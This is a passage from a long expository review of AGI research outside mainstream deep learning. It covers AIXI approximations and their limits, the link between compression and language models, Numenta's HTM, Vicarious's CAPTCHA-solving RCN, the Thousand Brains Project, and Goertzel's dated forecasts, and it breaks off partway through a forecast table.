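The agent first learned each problem with many random moves, then played 5,000 steps without random moves. The table lists the resources it needed for near-optimal play on a workstation with eight processor cores. The last column shows the result with the same learned model but a simpler planner, which tries each action and continues with random moves.

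| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward per step | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
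| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one door hides gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, but opening one after two answers that agree gains about 6.7. The agent had to learn all this, including what the listening signal meant. In Extended Tiger it also had to listen while sitting down and then stand up before opening a door, and the simpler planner failed.

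On most of the other problems, the simpler planner did almost as well, so the tests mainly show that the trees could learn a good model. Veness and colleagues suggest this too, and call their set of problems modest.

Veness and colleagues also compared the agent with two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and it matched or beat both on every problem. The comparison with U-Tree is less certain because its creator had not released the code, so they had to write their own version. They tuned it for each problem but could run it for only 50,000 steps in two days. Active-LZ could not attempt tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it has to list every possible observation at each step.

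The agent learned slowly. It needed half a million moves to play tic-tac-toe well against an opponent that moved at random, and five million steps for a poker game with three cards. Its designers chose the tree depth, planning horizon and amount of exploration separately for each problem, whereas Hammer and Lofthouse kept the same settings for all their tests of ONA.

### Pac-Man and the limits of the trees

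The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the player cannot see the whole maze. At each step, the agent received 16 bits describing the walls around it, any ghosts or food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states.

The agent improved over 250,000 steps, and more simulations per move improved it further. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its published scores stay below 2 points per step. A player loses 1 point per move and gains 10 per food pellet, so eating a pellet on every move would score 9 points per step, though no player could keep that up.

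The agent's short memory probably explains some of these weaknesses. In Pac-Man an action takes 2 bits, an observation 16 and a reward 8, which makes 26 bits per step. A context of 96 bits therefore covers fewer than four steps, so the trees can't take into account a ghost that went round a corner five moves ago.

Deeper trees would help only in some cases. If a bell rings every 1,000 steps, a short program can predict it by counting to 1,000, but a suffix tree would need a context that reaches back to the last ring. AIXI would find the short program, which the approximation cannot express. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) gives the T-Maze as an example of a problem beyond standard context trees, because the agent sees a sign at the start of a corridor and has to remember it until it reaches a junction. A later program solved the T-Maze with trees that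 can loop back on themselves.

Large observations are a worse problem. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, so a context of 96 bits would not cover even the top row. Even if the context were long enough to cover the image, the trees would treat each pattern of bits separately. If a cat moves one pixel to the left, many of the bits change, and what the agent learned from the first image may not apply to the second. Neural networks can learn features that the two images share. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

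More computing power alone would not have solved this, since extra simulations cannot correct a model that leaves out what matters. Daswani and colleagues report that a later agent from Hutter's group, hQL, did better at Pac-Man. It learned the value of actions directly from features of the history, without modelling every bit or running a search before each move.

### How a bad prior can trap AIXI

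One objection to AIXI itself is that its starting weights depend on the programming language, because the language determines how long each program is. For pure prediction, this hardly matters in the long run. If a 500-bit interpreter can translate one language into another, switching languages adds at most about 500 to the limit on prediction errors.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent has no such protection against a bad prior, because its actions determine what it observes. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that favours an arbitrary routine by giving high weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.

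Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the routine is worth 0.3. The designer of the prior can make the threat strong enough that any other action seems worth less than 0.01. AIXI will then keep to the routine. As long as it does, it will observe the same things in the threatening world as in the normal one, so it never receives evidence against the threat. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will be right a third of the time, whereas random guessing would be right half the time.

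The result also affects the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter published in 2007. They defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ *w*_ν·*V*_ν(π)

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, *V*_ν(π) is its expected reward in environment ν, and *w*_ν is the environment's weight, which is higher for simpler environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same programming language as the test. But Leike and Hutter prove that for some languages an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible, and that AIXI with a badly chosen language can score close to the minimum. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory". *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, doesn't set AIXI apart either, because every agent has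 this property when the test covers all computable environments.

One reply is that these languages are unnatural, which seems right, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. A rule that requires short translations to and from some standard language doesn't settle which language should be the standard, and it would still allow some dogmatic priors. With the threshold at 0.01, programs in the standard language need only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine, and if the routine is simple, the translation in the other direction is short too.

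Another reply is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts on it, can reduce the problem. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, BayesExp, that eventually acts well on average whatever the prior, but must try actions it expects to be disastrous. It can also meet the formal standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad.

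The objection refutes the claim that AIXI is a uniquely correct standard of intelligence. It is less serious for MC-AIXI-CTW, whose designers could see how their prior performed and had already added random exploration.

Other theorists have extended the definition. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows goals other than a sum of rewards. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts an action's total reward directly instead of modelling the environment, and proves that AIQI eventually acts almost optimally under certain assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses the problem that AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. None of this theoretical work has yet led to an agent that can compete with neural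 networks.

### Prediction, compression and language models

The theory has a closer connection to language models, because a good predictor is also a good compressor. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes how entropy coding, which gives likely symbols short codes, turns a predictor into a compressor. A symbol with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. If a model gives the correct next letter a probability of 0.9, storing it takes about 0.15 bits, and at a probability of 1/8 it takes 3 bits. The first stage of training a language model uses the average of this quantity as the error to reduce. Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, named their 2023 paper on the subject *Language Modeling Is Compression*.

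In 2006, Hutter founded the Hutter Prize for compressing a file of Wikipedia text as far as possible, on the theory that better compression requires more intelligence. The prize inspired *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which uses a neural network to look for short descriptions of visual puzzles.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to do Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a simple seven-instruction language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. If the programs had no limits and a network learned to predict their output perfectly, its predictions would match those of Solomonoff induction.

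They also trained networks on data from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting, the prediction algorithm in MC-AIXI-CTW, is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) matched its performance through training alone, but only on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols the Transformers failed, and an older type of network, the LSTM, did better.

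Larger networks were better at predicting the output of the random programs. The Transformers also became slightly more accurate at other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which suggests that they had learned some generally useful patterns. Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that their networks are universal predictors, and they point out that human-written text is much closer to the tasks people care about than the output of random programs is.

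A network that comes very close to the ideal can still do badly in unusual cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that if a predictor's training error is within η bits of the minimum, its extra error in an environment of complexity *K* can be as high as about η·2^*K*. If η is 0.001, the worst-case extra error is about 1 at a complexity of 10 bits and about a million at 30 bits. Training data rarely includes very complex environments, so mistakes there add almost nothing to the training error. Averaged over environments in proportion to their weight, the extra error is only about η. This could help explain why language models do well on broad tests but fail at some rare tasks, and it supports adding examples of rare but important tasks to the training data.

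Researchers disagree about how far the comparison with language models holds. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) supports the comparison, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives reason to think that Transformers have brought machine learning closer to universal induction. It also discusses what simplicity is relative to, the same problem AIXI faces in the choice of programming language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that training a network while keeping its weights small approaches the best possible compression as tasks become infinitely complex, but this result guarantees little about any particular network.

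Experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues support a modest version of the claim. Networks can learn to weigh many hypotheses at once, as Solomonoff induction does, at least for some kinds of data. This helps explain why models learn so much from predicting text, but engineers had been training models to predict text long before anybody justified it this way.

### From AIXI to DeepMind

Legg is the main link between AIXI and the AI industry. In 2008 he finished his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Hutter in Switzerland. Two years later he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company in 2014.

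Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter and David Silver all worked at universities or public bodies when they first presented their agent in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). Ng worked partly for Medicare Australia. Silver later led the development of AlphaGo at DeepMind. By 2024 Hutter and Veness were at Google DeepMind, along with Laurent Orseau and Elliot Catt, who also work on AIXI. Jan Leike, who helped show how badly AIXI can go wrong, worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in 2024.

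The theory gave this group a clear goal: a single agent that does well in as many environments as possible. It also gave them a way to discuss degrees of intelligence, which Legg, Hutter and their colleagues still use. Genewein and colleagues base their informal definitions of AGI and superintelligence on the Legg–Hutter measure, and treat AIXI as the upper limit that better and better systems could approach.

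AIXI's influence on DeepMind's methods is harder to find. AlphaGo and MC-AIXI-CTW both plan by simulating futures, but Veness and colleagues adapted their planner from a method that computer Go programs already used, so the resemblance does not show that AlphaGo's search came from AIXI. The work on general agents did contribute to a widely used test. Daswani and colleagues explain that several programs could soon solve the small problems from 2011, so researchers could no longer use them to tell which program was better. Veness and three other researchers then introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games that helped to replace those problems. DeepMind used it for its first well-known result, a neural network that learned to play from the pixels on the screen. The network had no mixture of programs or suffix trees, and it handled the kind of input that MC-AIXI-CTW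 could not.

More recently, researchers have used the theory to explain methods that already worked. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large predictor on varied data and then adding planning roughly follows AIXI's recipe, though they call the argument incomplete. They also write that "modern AI developments are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", a significant concession because Legg and Hutter are co-authors. As of December 2026, no frontier system runs MC-AIXI-CTW or a direct descendant.

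## Numenta, Vicarious and other companies that bet against mainstream deep learning

According to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*, the founder of Palm returned in 2002 to neuroscience, an early passion, and co-founded Numenta in 2005 to reverse-engineer the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The neocortex has much the same structure everywhere, although some regions handle vision and others hearing or language. Hawkins concluded that all these regions run the same basic algorithm, and that a computer could run it too.

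Numenta called its approach hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). The first version used Bayesian inference, which updates the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. From about 2010, Numenta used a different design based on sparse codes and a memory for sequences.

### Why sparse codes rarely collide

Only a small percentage of the neurons in a region of cortex are very active at any moment. HTM imitates this by representing each item with a few active cells out of a great many. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm*, a 2014 article that compares HTM with the frontal cortex, explains that this might be useful because similar items can share some active cells, and losing a few cells does little damage.

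Suppose there are 40 cells and each code uses four of them. The code for "dog" might be cells 3, 11, 24 and 37. There are 91,390 ways to choose four cells out of 40, so a random code has a 1 in 91,390 chance of matching the code for "dog".

Inputs are noisy, so HTM also accepts partial matches. If it requires three of the four cells, it will still recognise "dog" when cell 30 comes on in place of cell 37. Unrelated codes can also pass this test. There are four ways to choose three of the dog cells and 36 ways to choose a cell outside the code, so 144 codes match partially. Including the exact match, 145 codes pass, or about one in 630.

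Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, give the general formula. With *n* cells, *w* of them active, and a match defined as at least θ shared cells, the chance of a false match is

Σ_{b=θ}^{w} C(*w*, *b*)·C(*n* − *w*, *w* − *b*) / C(*n*, *w*)

where C(*n*, *w*) is the number of ways to choose *w* cells out of *n*. The odds improve very quickly with size. With 1,024 cells, 20 of them active, HTM can accept a code when only half of its cells match, and the chance of a false match is still below one in 10¹³. By contrast, in the standard computer code for text, changing a single bit turns an A into a C.

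Sparse codes also let HTM represent several possibilities at once by switching on the cells for all of them. If it combines 20 random codes, each with 20 of 1,024 cells on, about a third of the cells will be on. A new random code would be mistaken for one of the 20 only if all its cells fell within that third, a chance of about 1 in 5.5 billion.

These calculations assume that the codes are random. In practice, HTM is designed to give similar inputs overlapping codes, so that what it learns about a temperature of 20 degrees also applies at 21. The mathematics guarantees that unrelated codes rarely collide, but someone still has to decide which inputs count as similar.

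### How HTM predicts the next input

HTM arranges its cells in columns. In *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) tested a version with 2,048 columns of 32 cells each, in which every input activates 40 columns. All the cells in a column respond to the same input, and the context determines which of them fire.

If HTM is learning the sequences ABCD and XBCY, it has to keep track of whether a sequence began with A or X to predict what follows C. At first, B activates all 32 cells in each of its 40 columns. After training, a B that follows A activates one particular cell in each column, and a B that follows X activates different ones. These two groups of cells lead to different groups for C, one of which leads to D and the other to Y. With 32 cells to choose from in each of 40 columns, the same letter could have about 10⁶⁰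 different codes, depending on what came before.

Each cell has several segments, modelled on the branches of a neuron, and each segment is a list of connections to other cells. When more than 15 of a segment's connections come from active cells, the cell enters a "predictive state". If the next input activates the cell's column, the cell fires first and stops its neighbours from firing. If no cell in the column was in the predictive state, all 32 fire, which marks the input as unexpected. This also lets HTM handle missing context. If it receives B without an A or an X, all the B cells fire, and HTM goes on to predict both D and Y.

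In HTM's learning rule, every connection has a strength between 0 and 1 and counts only if its strength is above 0.5. A new connection starts at 0.21 and gains 0.1 each time it contributes to a correct prediction, so it starts to count after three. Connections that contribute to wrong predictions slowly weaken. Each change depends only on nearby activity, whereas standard training adjusts every weight in a network according to its effect on the final error. HTM can therefore learn from each input as it arrives, without storing a training set.

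### Numenta's tests of HTM

Cui and colleagues, all at Numenta, compared HTM mainly with the LSTM, then the leading neural network for sequences. Their first test used a stream of eight sequences separated by random symbols. HTM learned to predict every ending after seeing each symbol once. The LSTM also reached perfect accuracy, but the researchers had to retrain it every 1,000 symbols on the most recent 9,000.

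The experimenters then swapped the endings. HTM recovered quickly, while the retrained LSTM took much longer because its stored data still contained the old endings. An LSTM that learned continuously also recovered quickly, but its predictions never became perfect. HTM had a clearer advantage when each sequence had four possible endings, partly because the experimenters encoded each symbol for the LSTM as a list of 25 numbers. The average of four such lists may not resemble any of them.

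In a practical test, the experimenters predicted taxi demand in New York two and a half hours ahead. HTM and the LSTM were about equally accurate, and both did much better than three other methods. The experimenters had tuned the neural networks by hand but kept HTM's settings from the first test. When they altered the data to reduce morning traffic and increase night traffic by 20 per cent, HTM's error fell back within about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

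These are good results for HTM as a method that adapts quickly, but the LSTM had only 20 hidden units, so the results are weak evidence of how HTM would compare with a large network. HTM also had weaknesses that matter more for general intelligence. When a symbol inside a sequence was replaced with a random one, HTM lost track of the context and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. On sequences generated by a small artificial grammar, it scored 98.4 per cent against the LSTM's 100 per cent, because HTM memorised examples and the LSTM learned the grammar much faster. Cui and colleagues had tested HTM only on simple streams of numbers and categories, and did not know whether it could handle speech or video.

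Numenta's best-known application was anomaly detection. HTM predicts the next value in a stream, such as the temperature of a machine, and measures how far the actual value is from the prediction. It then compares this error with recent errors, so an unpredictable stream does not set off constant alarms.

*Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced a benchmark of 58 data files with hand-labelled anomalies. Detectors gain more points for detecting an anomaly early and lose points for false alarms and missed anomalies. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that never raised an alarm would score 0. HTM scored 64.7, ahead of Twitter's detector at 47.1, Etsy's at 35.7 and random alarms at 16.8. In one file, only HTM detected a subtle change in a machine's temperature that preceded a catastrophic failure.

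Lavin and Ahmad also worked at Numenta, which had designed the benchmark around qualities it thought important, including early detection and continuous learning. Their reasons for valuing these qualities are sensible, and they published the code and data so that others could add detectors. The main weakness is that the rival detectors were statistical methods rather than neural networks. Numenta's later comparison, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016), added a Bayesian method for detecting sudden changes.

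Other researchers have since used HTM in two ways that don't require it to be a route to general intelligence. *Cloud Failure Prediction with Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2021) applies it to performance data from computer systems, where continuous learning is useful. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* (2021) rebuilds the algorithm from known biological mechanisms so that neuroscientists can test it against brain recordings.

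### Vicarious's model of letters

Dileep George, who had helped develop HTM at Numenta, left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. Vicarious's main vision system, the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), was a generative model, meaning it represented how an image could be produced and recognised objects by finding the best explanation of the image it was given.

RCN had separate models for an object's contour and its surface. The contour model represented an A as an arrangement of strokes, and each stroke as an arrangement of short edges. The surface model divided the image into small patches and assumed that neighbouring patches had the same colour or texture unless a contour separated them. RCN could therefore recognise an A printed in tartan even if every A in its training data was plain black.

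Handwritten and distorted letters vary in shape, so RCN allowed each edge to move slightly. If every edge moved independently, the stroke would break, so RCN used lateral connections to make each edge's position depend on its neighbours. Suppose a stroke has ten edges and each can be on the left, in the centre or on the right. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If neighbouring edges may differ by at most one position, 8,119 combinations remain, all of them unbroken strokes.

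RCN used message passing to find the best combination without checking each one. The first edge sends its neighbour a score for each position, based on how well that position fits the image. The neighbour adds its own scores, keeps the best total for each of its three positions, and passes those totals on. Each pair of neighbours has seven permitted pairs of positions, and the stroke has nine links, so finding the best of the 8,119 strokes takes only 63 comparisons. In the full network the connections form loops, so message passing gives a good approximation but does not guarantee the best answer.

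To read a row of overlapping letters, RCN first worked upwards from the edges in the image to propose letters and their positions. It then worked back down from each proposed letter to check which edges it would account for. Finally, it chose a set of letters that together accounted for the image. This was useful for CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to distinguish people from programs, because the letters often touched and a program could not easily separate them before recognising them.

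### How data-efficient was it?

In 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could solve text CAPTCHAs 90 per cent of the time, a claim it later repeated on its website (Vicarious, 2020). In 2017 the company published a full account of its Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) in *Science*, reporting that RCN broke CAPTCHAs more accurately than rival deep-learning systems and needed several orders of magnitude less data. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of related work, explains that RCN learned from clean examples of letters in representative fonts, whereas earlier neural networks had used large sets of distorted ones.

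On reCAPTCHA, Google's version of the test, RCN read 66.6 per cent of the images completely correctly. Vicarious had announced a figure of 90 per cent in 2013, but did not publish enough detail at the time to show whether the two figures measure the same thing. A 66.6 per cent success rate was enough to defeat the test, since a program that fails can try again.

The claim about deep learning did not last long. Vicarious had released 5,500 labelled reCAPTCHA images, 500 for training and 5,000 for testing. A year later Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018), in *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on the same 500. Their networks also had to distinguish capitals from small letters, which RCN did not:

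| Reader | Images with at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| RCN | 33.4% |
| People | 12.6% |
| Convolutional network, original training images only | 21.7% |
| Same network, with artificially distorted copies | 12.9% |
| Larger network, with distorted copies | 12.3% |

RCN's one remaining advantage was that it could learn the letters without labelled CAPTCHAs, which would help anyone facing a new style of distortion with no examples. But 500 labelled images are easy to obtain, and when trained on that many, the convolutional network was much better than RCN, even without distorted copies of them.

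The distorted copies taught the network some of what Vicarious had built into RCN's structure. Yousef and colleagues stretched and bent the training images and reversed their colours, so the network learned that these changes do not affect what a word says. People still supplied this knowledge, but they did so through the data, and the network itself remained general. The same basic design also achieved the best results at the time on house numbers, licence plates and Arabic handwriting.

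Vicarious tried to extend its approach beyond vision with Schema Networks, also from 2017. The system learned which events cause which others and used this to plan. According to *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, Vicarious reported that Schema Networks learned faster and transferred better to new situations than two deep reinforcement learning systems. Vicarious ran this comparison itself, as Numenta did with its tests.

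### What the companies ended up selling

Vicarious had much more money than most AGI projects. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) puts its total funding at $250 million, from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Samsung. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for its failure to reach general intelligence. Vicarious turned to industrial robots, which it supplied as a service for tasks too varied for ordinary automation.

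In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Vicarious for an undisclosed sum. Phoenix and most of the engineers and business staff who moved went to Intrinsic, while George and a smaller group joined DeepMind's research team. Clark called the split slightly strange in *Import AI 293*, an AI research newsletter. It makes sense if Alphabet saw two separate assets, a robotics business and a few researchers with unusual ideas.

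Peter Voss had run into the conflict between products and research earlier. He founded Adaptive A.I. in 2001 to build general intelligence from a cognitive architecture. Unlike Numenta, it did not try to model the brain closely. The company finished its first engine in 2008 and began selling a product based on it. In Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, Voss says that commercial work helped validate the approach but shifted all the effort to specific solutions for customers, and that AGI research was "essentially halted".

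Voss formed a new company, AGI Innovations, in early 2014 to resume the work. The company had $4 million and planned to spend 30 months on a new prototype that would combine a deep understanding of language with perception and some ability to monitor its own thinking. He later started Aigo, which offers conversational assistants built on a cognitive architecture. His account is believable, but it comes from the founder and concerns a system that outsiders have hardly tested. Strong sales would show that the engine was useful for answering customers, but might reveal little about how general it was.

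Numenta also changed direction, from trying to replace standard neural networks to using what it had learned from the brain to make them cheaper. It had published its HTM software as the Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing, or NuPIC, and later gave the same name to a commercial product that runs large language models on ordinary processors instead of specialised chips.

### The Thousand Brains Project

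Hawkins had meanwhile developed a broader theory, which he presented in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. The cortex consists of many similar columns, which are much larger than HTM's 32-cell columns and each receive input from a small part of the body's senses. In Hawkins's theory, every cortical column learns complete models of objects, and the columns reach agreement by a kind of vote.

In January 2025 Numenta announced that the Thousand Brains Project would become an independent nonprofit, led by Viviane Clay with seven full-time staff. Hawkins became an adviser and board member. Numenta promised not to enforce its patents on the approach, and the code was already open-source. Numenta would continue to work on deep learning.

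The project's first system, Monty, recognises objects by moving a small sensor over them. It stores each object as a set of features at particular locations, such as a curved surface here and a sharp edge there. Each hypothesis specifies an object, its orientation, and the sensor's position on it. If the sensor is on a smooth curved surface that could belong to a mug or a soup can, Monty compares its models of the two and finds that they differ most at the mug's handle. It then moves the sensor to where the handle should be. Finding the handle there strengthens the mug hypothesis and weakens the soup can hypothesis. When Monty has several sensors, each with its own learning module, the modules share their hypotheses and need fewer movements.

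Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on simulated versions of 77 household objects. It had learned each object in 14 orientations:

| Test condition | Objects recognised | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
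| New orientations and noise, with every object blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last condition is the most informative because it shows that Monty recognises most objects by shape even when their colours are wrong. The deliberate movements helped less than the mug example suggests. In an experiment with a sensor that followed the surface like a finger, they raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

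Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, a common type of neural network for images. After one view of each object, Monty recognised about 50 per cent and a transformer trained from scratch about 30 per cent. A transformer already trained on 14 million other images learned to recognise the objects about as efficiently as Monty, but was worse at judging their orientation. When the systems learned the objects one at a time, the transformer forgot earlier ones, while Monty mostly remembered them.

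Monty needed about 528 million times less computation for training than the pre-trained transformer. This figure includes all of the transformer's pre-training, which covered more than 21,000 categories. The comparison is fair for someone starting from nothing, but most engineers would download the trained network. The computation Monty needs to recognise an object also grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. With 77,000 objects instead of 77, it would need about 1,000 times as much, unless the project finds a way for models to share parts.

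In *Major Milestone Alert*, a post to its online community, the Thousand Brains Project announced that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". Leadholm and colleagues were more careful, writing that they were not trying to show that Monty was better than all other learning systems. They all worked for the project, so an outside comparison would be valuable, preferably with real objects and with transformers that use standard methods for reducing forgetting.

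The project's ambitions go far beyond this benchmark. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) expect the same principles to work for any sense and any level of abstraction. The theory holds that people understand even mathematics and society through models like those they have of mugs. The 2025 tests covered single, rigid, stationary objects. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) extended the theory to objects composed of other objects, such as a mug with a logo on it. In January 2026, the team was still discussing how to show the advantages of modeling objects this way and whether to write a paper about it (Thousand Brains Project, *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models*, 2026).

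*Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (Goria, 2026), which came from outside the project, extended Monty to moving objects by adding the laws of motion to its hypotheses. The test objects included four boxes that looked and felt identical but had different weights hidden inside. After observing a few throws, the system could tell which box it was sensing, because each one tumbled differently. It did this more reliably than a version in which the physics ran as a separate module. The tests were run in simulation, a tracker supplied the object's motion, and Goria wrote the laws of physics into the program. Still, the tests show that other people can build on Monty and that its explicit hypotheses make it easy to add a new kind of evidence.

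### The new bets of 2026

As of December 2026, no frontier system runs HTM, RCN or Monty, but the idea of learning from the brain has attracted more money than ever.

In February 2026 George left Google DeepMind to become head of AI at Astera, a research organisation co-founded by Jed McCaleb. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion to the work over the next decade, at least four times what Vicarious raised. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, also from DeepMind, joined to lead research on world models, which predict how a situation will develop and can be used for planning.

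Astera's plan differs from those of Numenta and Vicarious. It has its own neuroscience programme, led by Doris Tsao, who studies how neural activity produces perception. George's team is meant to get design ideas from Tsao's discoveries, and the neuroscientists are meant to get research questions from the team's engineering problems. Astera intends to share its work openly and, with a ten-year commitment, is under less pressure to find a product than Vicarious was. It is also recruiting people to build large-scale machine learning systems, so its disagreement with mainstream AI is now about architecture rather than the value of scale.

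McCaleb accepts that scaling has produced remarkable results and will probably continue to do so. The case for an alternative is that current systems cannot plan over long periods, learn continuously or learn from a few examples as people do. The claim about planning already looks too strong, since leading models can complete some software tasks in METR's tests that take human experts many hours. Continuous learning is a better target for an alternative, and HTM and Monty did best at it in their developers' tests. Astera's announcement contains a research plan but no results from the new team.

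Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, cites a *Wired* report that Flourish, a company founded in 2025, raised $500 million in June at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Jeff Bezos, who had also invested in Vicarious, provided about a fifth of the money. The founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist whose previous company developed a wristband that controls devices through hand gestures.

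Flourish estimates that a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information, and it hopes to reduce AI's energy use by more than a factor of ten. Numenta mostly used other people's published neuroscience, but Flourish plans to run its own laboratory, with electron microscopes that can show the structure of cortical columns in great detail. This should produce better data, but a detailed map of the connections would not necessarily reveal the algorithm they carry out. Hawkins spent two decades looking for that algorithm with a great deal of data already available.

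The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years and has not yet reported any results. In the meantime, it plans to release a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and is in talks with a chipmaker about a processor to run it.

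## What the founders forecast and how the forecasts turned out

Flourish's hope of a breakthrough within five years has a precedent. In early 2007 Goertzel said that his Novamente project could reach AGI in five years. Between 2006 and 2013 he and his colleagues named at least six different years for human-level AI, a childlike version of it, or the Singularity, when machines smarter than people start to transform the world. All six years have passed, and OpenCog had achieved none of these in any of them. But most of the forecasts were conditional on funding, which makes it harder to judge what the misses show.

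### The dates

The earliest of these forecasts comes from Goertzel's 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live from a later conference, wrote that Goertzel said he now had just seven years left. The forecast was for ten years "if we really tried", and he ended by asking for money and C++ programmers.

Goertzel (2007) gave a different date for each route to AGI. He guessed that emulating the human brain would take until about 2040, because nobody understood its higher functions. He thought computer science could quite possibly produce AGI by 2020 if somebody made a concerted effort to fund it, and that Novamente could do it in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". He was unsure of these dates, saying that it was much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that 2020 had "a nice ring to it". Novamente was then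 about 40 per cent complete and had three full-time staff.

In 2011 the roadmap on OpenCog's website put "Full-On Human Level AGI" between 2019 and 2021. Around the same time, Goertzel and Yu drafted *OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a four-year plan for a system with roughly the general intelligence of a child of three or four. The most detailed plan was Goertzel's *AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (2013), which he addressed to the foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. He proposed to build a childlike system in five years and a human-level one in eight.

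The later forecasts cannot be judged yet. In 2020, Goertzel expected human-level AGI in five to 20 years, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* By early 2024, he had shortened that to three to eight years, according to Koetsier's interview with him in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had studied under Hutter, estimated in 2023 that there was an 80 per cent chance of human-level AI within 13 years, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*

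| Made in | By | Claim | Condition | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, repeated 2009 | Goertzel | A positive Singularity | "If we really tried" | 2016 | Did not happen |
| 2007 | Goertzel | AGI from Novamente | Enough money, and everything going right | 2012 | Did not happen |
| 2007 | Goertzel | AGI through computer science | A concerted funding effort | 2020 | Did not happen |
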